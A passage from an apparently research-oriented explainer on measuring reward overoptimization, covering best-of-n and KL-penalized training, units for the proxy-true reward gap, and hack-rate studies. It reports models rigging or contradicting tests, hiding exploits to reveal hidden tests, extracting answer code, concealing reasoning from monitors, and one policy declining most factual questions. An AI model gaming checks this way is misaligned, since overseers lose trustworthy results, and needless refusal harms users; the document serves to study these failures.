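| 2 | 0.085 | 0.061 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.62 |

The chances in each row include the chance that all earlier attempts failed. Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where a pass is more likely to be wrong than right. The developer should stop after two attempts if the penalty is 1, and after one attempt if it is 2. If the penalty is below about 0.6, even hard tasks are worth resampling without limit.

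The penalty can also produce a peak, which the binary curve lacked. In the earlier two-prompt example, a penalty of 1 makes the average true reward rise to 0.27 at 36 samples, drop to 0.14 at 256 and turn negative by 4,096. The verifier and the returned responses are unchanged, so whether the plot shows overoptimization depends on whether the true reward counts a wrong answer as worse than no answer.

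Stroebl and colleagues found differences between models that they couldn't explain. With more attempts, the share of wrong solutions rose sharply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, so those models could use many more samples when the penalty was low. The team also did not estimate the penalty for any real product.

### Reinforcement learning can change precision

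In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty behaves much like best-of-n. The training objective is the pass rate minus β times the KL from the base policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the ideal solution. It multiplies the probability of every passing response by exp(1/β), then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. The passing responses keep their relative probabilities, so precision stays the same.

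The ideal policy's KL follows the same formula as best-of-n, where Q is now the pass rate that training reaches. No other policy reaches that pass rate with less KL, so no method uses KL more efficiently than best-of-n when the reward is binary.

The effect of a given β depends on how often the base policy already passes. Reaching a 90% pass rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the base policy passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. The β that gives the easier prompt from earlier a 90% pass rate would give the hard prompt a pass rate of about 14%, with a gap of 0.13. Best-of-22 gives the easier prompt the same pass rate, but the hard prompt's gap is only 0.04. The two methods therefore produce different average gaps even when both preserve precision on each prompt.

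As β shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base policy restricted to passing responses. Its KL from the base policy is ln(1/q), the lowest of any policy that always passes. Without a KL penalty, the filtered model scores no higher than a policy that always gives the same passing response, whether that response is correct or an exploit.

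A small change in KL can accompany a large change in precision. For a policy that always passes, the total KL is ln(1/q) plus the KL from the filtered model to the policy. On the easier prompt, the filtered model has a KL of 2.30 nats and an accuracy of 80%. Keeping only the correct responses adds 0.22 nats, and so does lowering accuracy to 50%. Two policies can both have a 100% pass rate and a KL of 2.53 nats even though one is always right and the other is wrong half the time. Anyone plotting a policy trained against a verifier therefore has to estimate precision again at every checkpoint, because pass rate and KL together do not determine it.

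Training on hard prompts could lower precision. On the hard prompt above, nine out of ten passing responses are wrong, so most of the reinforcement goes to wrong responses. The same network answers every prompt, so a behavior it learns on hard prompts, such as special-casing the tests, may spread to easier ones. Best-of-n cannot cause this spread because it doesn't change the network's weights.

Dymetman argues that a KL penalty may fail to keep a real network near the filtered model. To match that model, the network must give every passing response the right relative probability, but it can easily memorize one passing response. When β is small, a slightly higher pass rate outweighs any loss of variety, so training favors policies that concentrate on a few responses.

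A toy model shows the effect. It generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, so nine sequences pass. The network's only input is the previous token, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the last. With β = 0.2, the trained network put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and with β = 0.1 it put 97% on one of them. The filtered model would put about 49% on the six passing sequences that contain two different tokens. A network that could represent the filtered model exactly also collapsed when β was small, because of the path training took.

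The toy verifier makes no mistakes, so the collapse reduces variety without lowering precision. But if the surviving response were one that a faulty verifier wrongly passed, precision would fall to zero. Dymetman describes the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. He cites studies in which training against verifiers improved a model's first attempt but reduced the share of problems it solved in many attempts, sometimes to below the base model's share. The ideal solution could not cause such a loss, because it raises the pass rate on every prompt where the base policy sometimes passes.

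Rao and colleagues' training runs offer weak evidence that false passes can do lasting damage. They repeatedly sampled solutions, paired a passing response with a failing one, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer the passing one. With 16 samples per problem, average accuracy fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. They attribute this to wrong solutions that passed, but a drop this small could have other causes. In the runs with corrupted answer keys, the model trained with 16 samples matched far more of the corrupted answers, yet it finished at 19.1%, while the model trained with two samples fell to 12.7%. The team attributes the two-sample model's fall to a shortage of useful training pairs.

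## Can the gap between proxy and true reward be put in common units?

The gap between proxy and true reward can only partly be put in common units. Researchers can remove the arbitrary zero and scale from a reward model's scores or a judge's grades, but every unit that does this treats pass-or-fail rewards differently from graded ones. The measured gap also depends on what is used in place of true reward, which usually changes with the type of reward.

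### What goes wrong with raw scores

Suppose optimization raises the share of correct answers from 0.40 to 0.50. The table gives invented scores from three proxies for this change, along with each score minus the share of correct answers.

| Proxy | Score before | Score after | Gap after | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Judge's grade, 1 to 10 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
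| Verifier's pass rate | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The judge looks worst by the final gap, but only because its grades are larger numbers. Wahi warns that the gap depends on the proxy's units and offset, and advises against using it to compare unrelated benchmarks before calibration. Subtracting the gap that existed before optimization removes the offset but not the unit. Replacing a proxy score p with a·p + b changes the growth in the gap to a times the proxy gain, minus the true gain, so b drops out but a remains. The reward model looks worst by growth in the gap, but grading from 10 to 100 instead of 1 to 10 would raise the judge's growth to 9.9 and make the judge look worst again.

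### Standard deviations

One way to put the two rewards in common units is to subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both measured on a fixed set of outputs. This removes each reward's offset and scale but keeps the relative distances between its scores. For example, Aouad and colleagues divide every gain in gold reward by one fixed standard deviation so they can compare proxies of different sizes.

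A gap measured in standard deviations depends on the set of outputs used to calculate them. If the set covers many prompts, the standard deviation includes differences between prompts as well as between answers to the same prompt. A reward model trained on comparisons within a prompt can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt without changing its predictions, and differences in these constants increase the standard deviation. Suppose proxy and gold rewards both have a standard deviation of 1 within a prompt, and the constants double the proxy's variance across prompts. A proxy gain of 1 then counts as only 0.71 standard deviations. If gold reward rises by 0.71, the gap appears to be zero.

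Pass-or-fail rewards cause a bigger problem. If the base policy passes with probability q, the standard deviation is √[q(1 − q)], so reaching a 100% pass rate is a gain of

(1 − q)/√[q(1 − q)] = √[(1 − q)/q].

Going from 50% to 100% is therefore a gain of 1 standard deviation, while going from 1% to 100% is a gain of about 10. The larger gain takes a KL of at least ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. At nearly the same KL, 4.5 nats, the earlier ceiling of √(2K) standard deviations limits a normally distributed reward to a gain of about 3, less than a third of the verifier's.

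The normal ceiling assumes that extreme scores are very rare, so it doesn't apply to this verifier, where a pass lies ten standard deviations above the mean but occurs once in a hundred samples. Mroueh shows that for some rewards with heavier tails, the ceiling gains an extra term proportional to KL. A plot in standard deviations would still make a verifier on a hard task look far more responsive to optimization than a reward model, regardless of their errors.

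It can also reverse a ranking. The next table compares two tasks on which 80% of passing responses are correct and the verifier never rejects a correct one. In both, selection raises the pass rate to 100% without changing the 80% share.

| | Base policy passes 50% | Base policy passes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses after selection | 20% | 20% |
| Proxy gain, in standard deviations | 1.00 | 9.95 |
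| Gold gain, in standard deviations | 0.82 | 8.89 |
| Growth in the gap, in standard deviations | 0.18 | 1.06 |
| Unmatched share of the proxy gain, in standard deviations | 18% | 11% |
| Unmatched share of the proxy gain, in percentage points | 20% | 20% |

Users receive the same share of wrong answers on both tasks. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between proxy and true reward grows almost six times as much on the harder task, but a smaller share of the proxy gain is unmatched by a gain in true reward.

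### Win rates against the base policy

Beirami and colleagues define the win rate as the chance that a response from the optimized policy outscores one from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. This puts logits, grades and passes on the same scale from 0 to 1, with the base policy always at 0.5. The win rate uses only the order of the scores, so stretching them has no effect as long as their order stays the same.

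For a graded proxy without ties, the win rate of best-of-n over the base model under the proxy's own scores depends only on the budget n. Comparing best-of-n with a fresh base sample involves n + 1 responses, each equally likely to score highest, so the win rate is n/(n + 1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives the highest possible win rate at each KL and finds that it is the same for every prompt and that best-of-n nearly reaches it. Every graded proxy would therefore have the same proxy curve, and only the gold curves could differ.

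A verifier's proxy win rate curve is lower because many responses tie. For pass-or-fail rewards, the win rate is 0.5 plus half the rise in the pass rate over the base policy's. If the base policy passes half the time, the win rate cannot exceed 0.75. Suppose best-of-256 reaches a gold win rate of 0.70 with both this verifier and a graded judge. The gap between proxy and gold win rates is then about 0.05 for the verifier and about 0.30 for the judge. Comparing the gold win rates directly avoids this false difference.

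Win rates also discard the size of each win or loss. A slightly weaker essay counts as the same loss as a refusal that cites an invented rule. At large budgets, the proxy's win rate is already close to its maximum of 1, so it can barely rise. Between best-of-16 and best-of-256, it rises only from 0.94 to 0.996, while the average of a normally distributed score rises from about 1.8 to 2.8 standard deviations above the base policy's average.

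Researchers estimate a response's rank by comparing it with a sample of base responses. With a sample of 256, two new responses that both outrank the whole sample receive the same rank, even if one is far rarer. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes training rewards built from such ranks. The estimated rank is correct on average at any fixed score, but a reward that rises ever more steeply with rank is overestimated on average, mainly near the top of the range. Reusing the same base sample throughout training keeps the error fixed, so further steps don't average it out.

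*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) bounds the loss in win rate from replacing one reward with another in terms of how often the two disagree about which of two responses is better. Researchers can measure that disagreement with ordinary comparison data, for raters and judges as well as reward models.

### Calibrated probabilities of being correct

On tasks with right and wrong answers, a researcher could convert each score into a probability of being correct by grouping the base model's responses by score and measuring the share of each group that is correct. If 80% of the responses that a judge grades 9 are correct, a 9 becomes 0.80. If only 55% of the responses with that grade are correct after training, the gap for them is 0.25, or 25 fewer correct answers per 100 responses than expected.

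The researcher has to calibrate the verifier as well. In the two verifier examples above, a pass is worth 0.80 after calibration, and 80% of the selected responses are correct, so the gap is zero. Without calibration, a pass counts as 1.00 and the gap is 0.20. If the researcher calibrated only the judge, the plotted gap would include the verifier's ordinary errors but not the judge's.

Calibration changes what the gap measures as well as its unit. The calibrated gap measures how much worse the scorer has become since the base policy, excluding errors that were already present. A verifier's calibrated gap can still grow when prompts differ. In the earlier mixture of an easier and a hard prompt, 79% of the base policy's passing responses were correct, compared with only 45% of the responses returned by best-of-4,096. The calibrated gap is therefore 0.34, down from 0.55 before calibration.

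This unit requires a definite right answer, which a summary or an essay doesn't have. Gao and colleagues' rescaling used the probability that one response beats another, which works for these tasks but doesn't measure how often a response is acceptable.

### The share of the gain that is not real

The capture index expresses the gap without units, as one minus the ratio of gold gain to proxy gain. It is 0 when gold reward keeps pace with the proxy, 1 when gold reward does not improve, above 1 when it falls, and negative when it gains more than the proxy.

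The ratio still depends on how researchers scale the two gains. In the earlier example, where the proxy's independent errors have a third of the variance of true quality, 25% of the proxy gain is not matched by a gain in true quality. If each gain is divided by its own standard deviation, that share falls to 13%, because the errors widen the proxy's spread and so make its scaled gain smaller.

An imperfect proxy therefore has a positive index even if optimization finds no special exploit. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive a formula that helps to work out how large it should be. Let λ be the weight of the KL penalty and r the proxy reward. For the policy that ideally balances the two, the gain in any other reward g is a covariance under the base policy:

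gain in g = Cov(g, w), where w = exp(r/λ)/E[exp(r/λ)].

If r and g are jointly normal, this equals Cov(g, r)/λ, and the gain in the proxy is Var(r)/λ. When both have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio of the first gain to the second is ρ, the correlation between r and g, so the capture index is 1 − ρ at every KL. Researchers can estimate the covariance from base samples before training, but if those samples contain no exploit, researchers cannot tell from them what happens once the policy finds one.

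The ratio is also unreliable when the proxy gain is small. An error of 0.05 standard deviations in the gold gain shifts the index by 0.5 if the proxy gained 0.1, but only by 0.05 if it gained 1. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues calculate the index only when the proxy has gained at least 0.25 standard deviations.

### The index after 600 steps of training

That study is the most complete attempt to measure the gap in a common unit. Wang, Du and colleagues pooled outputs from three fine-tuned base policies on held-out prompts and used them to standardize every reward. The gold reward was the average of two standardized 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1. The two models' scores correlated at 0.925 on the pooled outputs.

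Averaging the two scores changes the unit slightly, because they are imperfectly correlated and their average varies less than either one. The average has a standard deviation of about 0.98 here. If the correlation were 0.5, the standard deviation would be 0.87, and even a proxy that matched the gold reward perfectly would have an index of 0.13 after standardization.

The team then trained two policies, each against two proxy reward models with nearly equal accuracy, and ran each combination three times. The table gives the capture index after 600 steps, and at a KL of 4 nats for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

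| Policy and proxy | Step 600 | Reinforcement learning, 4 nats | Best-of-n, 4 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 0.43 | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

Each of the two proxies has a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold reward, so the normal approximation predicts an index of 0.29 if the same correlation holds among answers to a single prompt. The best-of-n values are close to that, which suggests that ordinary scoring error could account for most of them. After 600 steps, all four values are clearly higher, which is consistent with the policies having learned to exploit their proxies.

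Even at the highest index, 0.66, gold reward still rose by about a third of a standard deviation for every standard deviation that proxy reward rose. In the first run with the Qwen policy and proxy, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, mainly because proxy reward kept rising after gold reward had leveled off. Across the main runs, gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The team smoothed the curves before measuring this drop because the highest of many noisy points is usually above the true peak. In simulations with no real decline, the measured drop averaged 0.09 without smoothing and 0.02 with it.

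The values at step 600 compare the policies at different KL divergences: 112 and 119 nats for the Qwen policies, and 179 and 261 for the Llama policies. The team attributes the Llama policies' higher index to their weaker starting point, which they think left less real quality to gain. All four cases used the same type of reward and the same common unit, so the differences come from the specific policy, the specific proxy and the KL reached.

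Measuring from the starting point also removed a constant bias. Proxies rated outputs from their own model family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too generously relative to other proxies, even with a single sample, and under best-of-n this bias barely changed up to 256 samples. It would widen the total gap in a plot, but it cancels out of the capture index.

Policies with nearly equal indices can behave very differently. The Qwen policy had an index of 0.41 with one proxy and 0.43 with the other. When the team asked about nonexistent studies, laws and companies, the version trained against the Qwen proxy invented details 97% of the time. The version trained against the Llama proxy did so only 17% of the time, but it left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

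### What stands in for the truth

Rescaling cannot make the stand-ins for true reward equally strict. The studies covered so far used different ones for each kind of proxy.

| Proxy | Stand-in for true reward | Error it can reveal | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | Larger reward model, as in Aouad and colleagues' experiments | Poor imitation of the larger model | Mistakes in the larger model's own preferences |
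| AI judge | Stronger judge, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments | Tricks that fool only the weaker judge | Tricks that fool both |
| Unit tests | Longer test suite, as in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments | Bugs outside the original tests | Faults that neither suite tests |
| Answer checker | Human experts, as in Rao and colleagues' experiments | Right answers with faulty reasoning | Flaws the experts overlook |
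| Timed human approval | Answer key from untimed readers, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments | Wrong answers that persuade hurried raters | Poor explanations of right answers |

The choice of checker can matter more than the choice of unit. In Rao and colleagues' recheck of passing solutions, human experts found about twice as many errors as one language model and four times as many as another. If a plot used experts to check solutions trained or selected with the verifier, and a language model to check those from the judge, the verifier could look worse only because its checkers were stricter.

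Wahi recommends stating what the independent evaluation measures. New test questions graded by the same judge can reveal that a system has memorized the old ones, but not that it has learned to exploit the judge. Using a different judge on the same questions can reveal that exploitation but not the memorization. A panel of judges doesn't help if its members share a bias, as Iyengar showed with majority votes.

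### When proxy and gold make the same mistake

An error shared by the proxy and gold rewards can make the gap between proxy and true reward look smaller than it is. In an invented example, training raises proxy reward by 2.0 on a common scale, of which 0.8 comes from true quality, 0.7 from a preference for longer answers, and 0.5 from errors unique to the proxy. If the gold reward has the same preference for length, it rises by 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, so the measured gap is 0.5 instead of 1.2.

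| | Measured against the gold reward | Measured against true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Growth in the gap | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Share of the proxy gain that is not real | 25% | 60% |

The plot shows less than half of the gap. If a second gold model had half the first one's bias toward length, averaging the two would raise the measured growth only to about 0.68. The researcher could at least tell from their disagreement that one of them was wrong.

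In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the gold models also labeled the comparisons used to train the proxies, so a proxy that learned a mistake from those labels would look accurate. Wang, Du and colleagues therefore compared the gold reward with two judges from another model family, Gemma 4. The judges agreed with it on about 85% and 86% of 444 pairs, while the gold models agreed with each other on 91%. That figure could be higher because the gold models share errors or because the Gemma judges are noisier.

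Other checks suggest that the gold models do not share all of the proxies' weaknesses. The shorter answer won 55.6% of the gold-labeled pairs, so the labels did not simply favor longer answers. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the proxies gave about the same score to responses that accepted it and responses that did not, while the gold reward scored those that accepted it 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower.

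Gold errors can also make the gap look too wide. If a policy learns a correct but unfamiliar method and the gold judge marks it wrong, a real improvement looks like gaming on the plot. Agreement on base outputs cannot rule out either kind of error, because optimization may produce responses that were rare or absent when the researchers checked the gold reward.

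## Where do hack rates and severity scores fit?

A hack rate can replace the gap between proxy and true reward on the vertical axis, and it avoids the gap's problems with units. But two hack rates at the same KL are comparable only if the researchers counted the same behaviors as hacks and the base policies hacked about equally often. A hack rate also gives a harmless shortcut the same weight as a destructive one. Severity scores can correct that, but only if people agree on how bad each hack is.

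### Why coding studies count hacks

In coding and agent tasks, the pass rate rises whether a model writes better code or tampers with the tests. Measuring true reward requires a second, stricter check for every task, and many long agent tasks don't have one. Researchers can still search a run for signs of tampering, and each hack they find points to a loophole developers can try to close.

But a hack rate does not measure the gap. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with a planted loophole. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would grade the solution but didn't show it, so a model could write its own. They counted a response as a hack if the model's own tests passed code that failed the real tests. They also counted every response with rigged tests, even if the code was correct or failed those tests. The table compares these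 cases with an ordinary bug that a developer's tests miss.

| Response | Passes | Correct | Adds to the gap | Counts as a hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code with rigged tests | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong code that the model's own tests pass | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong code that rigged tests fail anyway | No | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong code with a bug that the developer's tests miss | Yes | No | Yes | No |

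A policy could therefore have a high hack rate and no gap, or a wide gap and no hacks.

### What fixes the number

Definitions of a hack vary. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, argues that the validity of a test score depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

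*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes most of the judgment from counting hacks by making the tasks impossible. The researchers edited the unit tests of two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and told the models to follow the specification. A model can then pass only by breaking the instructions, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. When they changed one expected value per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software projects, but on only 2.9% of tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. These rates describe tasks that a model cannot pass honestly, and the same model may have no reason to cheat on a solvable task.

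Most studies need a detector, and detectors miss hacks. Zhong and colleagues' language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on a second version of the SWE-bench tasks, in which two tests contradict each other. With those SWE-bench detection rates and no false alarms, a study would have reported a rate between 23% and 35%. Detection can also get worse during training. Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that if developers include a monitor's verdict in the training reward, models can learn to hide their reasoning while still hacking. The detected hack rate would then fall as KL grew, even if the true rate did not.

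A hack rate depends on its denominator as much as on the detector. Rogero cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode. He also cites Cursor, a coding tool company that had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If 70% of runs had succeeded, those hacks would account for 44% of all runs, and any hacks in failed runs would raise the total. The overall rate also depends on how many tasks have a loophole. If a fifth of the tasks are exploitable and a model hacks half of those, its overall rate is 10%.

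More attempts give a model more chances to hack. If a model cheats in 5% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, it cheats at least once in 40% of ten-attempt runs. Real attempts are not independent. When Zhong and colleagues allowed up to ten submissions instead of one, with feedback on failed tests, the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks rose only from 33% to 38%.

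The instructions can matter more than any of this. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. The prompts made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original, solvable tasks. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting GPT-5 flag a faulty task for a person and stop work reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, and hiding the tests reduced cheating to near zero. Wahi therefore recommends holding the environment and available actions fixed when comparing optimization methods, and reporting any change to them as part of the intervention.

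Prompts can also change how far apart two models appear. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card (its published test report) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates on impossible tasks:

| Task and prompt | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added instruction | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding, instruction against hacking | 20.0% | 37.5% |
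| Computer use, neutral prompt | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Computer use, instruction against hacking | 3.8% | 31.6% |

On coding, the older model's rate is 1.2 times the newer one's without the instruction and 1.9 times with it. On computer use, Mythos Preview's rate is lower with the instruction, while Opus 4.6's is higher.

### One model, three time horizons

Once researchers detect hacks, they still have to decide how to score them. METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code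 that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are for the same model. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but this probably understates what the model could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Discarding the runs with cheating avoids this problem but left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not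 far ahead of its competitors.

On a reward plot, counting cheats as successes gives the proxy curve, and counting them as failures gives one version of the true-reward curve. The gap between the curves would therefore depend on the choice to score cheats as failures, as well as on how often the model cheated.

### The least KL behind a hack rate

A hack rate does set a lower limit on KL. Suppose the base policy hacks with probability h and the optimized policy with probability H. Sort all responses into hacks and non-hacks. By the chain rule, the total KL has three parts:

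KL = H ln(H/h) + (1 − H) ln[(1 − H)/(1 − h)] + H·KL(among hacks) + (1 − H)·KL(among non-hacks)

The first two terms together measure the change in how often the policy hacks. The others measure changes in which hacks and which non-hacks it produces. Neither of those can be negative, so

KL ≥ H ln(H/h) + (1 − H) ln[(1 − H)/(1 − h)].

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Summarizing responses, here as "hack" or "no hack", never increases the KL between two policies. The minimum KL has the same formula as the KL of best-of-n under a pass-or-fail verifier, with hacks in place of passes. The table gives it in nats.

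| Hack rate before optimization | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.06 | 6.21 | 12.11 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 2.76 | 5.89 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.83 | 2.38 |

Hack rates at equal KL partly reflect how common the hack was before training. At a KL of 1 nat, a policy that began with a hack rate of 0.1% can reach at most about 22%, while one that began at 5% can reach about 56%. If the first policy trained against a verifier and the second against an AI judge, the judge could look much easier to game, even if both scorers accepted every hack.

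The minimum KL divergence holds for an imperfect detector too, provided the researchers use the same one before and after optimization. Both rates must also count the same unit, such as single attempts or ten-attempt runs. Suppose a policy hacks in 5% of single attempts and training doesn't change it. Comparing that 5% with the 40% of ten-attempt runs that contain a hack would imply a KL divergence of at least 0.56 nats, when the true value is zero.

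Developers can also use the minimum to check a training log. If the hack rate rose from 0.1% to 50% but the log shows 0.5 nats, the logged figure can't be the total KL from the base policy. It may be a per-token average or the KL from a more recent policy.

A large KL does not imply a high hack rate, because harmless changes to a policy can produce any amount of KL. A large KL can also arise without training. When a looser prompt raised GPT-5's hack rate from 1% to 92%, the KL between its behavior under the two prompts was at least 4.0 nats.

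### Predicting which exploit comes first

The starting hack rate also helps predict which exploit a policy will learn. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, using an AI judge's verdict as the only reward. They tracked 14 types of empty answer that judges sometimes accept, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each type, they measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The product of these two rates is the type's exposure. Multiplying exposure by the 256 responses in each training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

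In one run, the starting policy made a false claim of authority, such as having used an "advanced algorithm", in 2.1% of responses, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. That gives about 3.3 rewarded exploits per step. The policy vaguely asserted that a theorem proves the answer in only 0.6% of responses, but the judge accepted this 90% of the time, which gives about 1.4 per step. The policy learned to exploit the false claim of authority first.

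Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 exploit types. Raising the combined rate to 50% would take a KL divergence of at least 3.9 nats. The team therefore fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, replacing about a quarter of them with exploits and varying how often each type appeared. If the fine-tuned model produced exploits as often as it had seen them in training, the minimum would fall to about 0.14 nats.

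The team ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. A run counted as exploited once one type of accepted wrong answer had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. Twelve runs were exploited, and in all 12 the first type to rise was the one with the highest exposure. It was the type the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the type the policy produced most often in 2.

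Those 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned models, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six further runs give better evidence, because each used a new starting model and only two seeded types of exploit. The team chose each pair of exploits so that exposure predicted a different first exploit than either the judge's acceptance rate or the policy's production rate did, and recorded its predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs, and each onset fell within the predicted range of steps.

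The judge's acceptance rate alone was nearly as good as exposure at the easier task of separating exploited types from unexploited ones. In the 24 core runs, it ranked an exploited type above an unexploited one 94% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how easily it could be exploited. One judge with a balanced accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model its developers had built it from, with 93.3%, was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

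Initial exposure does not predict what happens after the policy adopts its first exploit. In three of the six two-exploit runs, the other exploit later replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. The study used one small policy, 14 known exploit types and artificially raised starting rates, so it does not test whether a larger model would find new exploits.

### When exploitation begins

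Across the 12 exploited runs, the onset step was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted line puts onset at about step 138 for two rewarded exploits per step and step 67 for four. Each exploit had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before onset. This is consistent with a policy needing a few hundred rewarded examples to learn an exploit, and reaching that number sooner when exposure is higher.

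The number needed depends on the difficulty of the problems. No run on easy problems was exploited, even for types with up to 9.4 expected rewards per step. Under GRPO's group comparison, a reward is worth more when few other responses to the same problem earn one. With q as the share of responses that the judge accepts and eight responses per group, the training signal from one rewarded response is

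√[7(1 − q)/(8q)].

At the start of training, the more easily fooled judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore produced a training signal of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones, pushing the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on the hard problems. The two sets of problems also had different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect.

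Deng and colleagues found that the timing of hacking also depends on the rest of the training setup. They ran 325 training runs with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were hacks. A policy with a higher initial hack rate sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. For the same initial policy, the onset step changed with the order of the problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate. It also varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

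This does not contradict the exposure result. Lyu and colleagues tested which of several exploits would rise first under fixed training settings, while Deng and colleagues varied the settings to test when hacking would dominate. Deng and colleagues' initial hack rate also includes attempts that earn no reward, and exposure excludes them.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict onset. For each problem, it tracks the chances of a correct response, a hack or anything else. It learns from a few real runs how a reward for one kind of response on one problem changes behavior on the others. Trained on ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the median onset for eight new setups of the larger model with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each setup. Both methods had zero error on one of the eight, probably because hacking never became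 dominant there and both defaulted to the last step. Without that setup, the errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%.

The simulator also helped the team choose four problem orders that delayed the onset of hacking by 97% on average compared with four standard ones. Starting with easy problems made hacking begin earlier. The team suggests this is because the hard problems are then grouped late in training, when correct responses are rarer and compete less with hacks. This explanation agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding about difficulty.

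### Are rewarded exploits a better axis than nats?

The number of rewarded exploits is more useful than KL for predicting when a policy learns a known exploit. It doesn't grow just because responses get longer or their phrasing changes harmlessly. It also has the same meaning for different pass-or-fail rewards. Researchers could show the same exploit to raters, an AI judge and a unit-test suite, then multiply each acceptance rate by how often the policy produces the exploit.

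The count works less well than KL as a general axis because someone has to know the exploits in advance. It must also account for problem difficulty, since an exploit on easy problems with 9.4 expected rewards per step would collect about 2,800 in 300 steps without taking over. Lyu and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the training signal each exploit would receive. This estimate ranked an exploited type above an unexploited one 99% of the time. The correction is specific to GRPO, and other algorithms would need their own.

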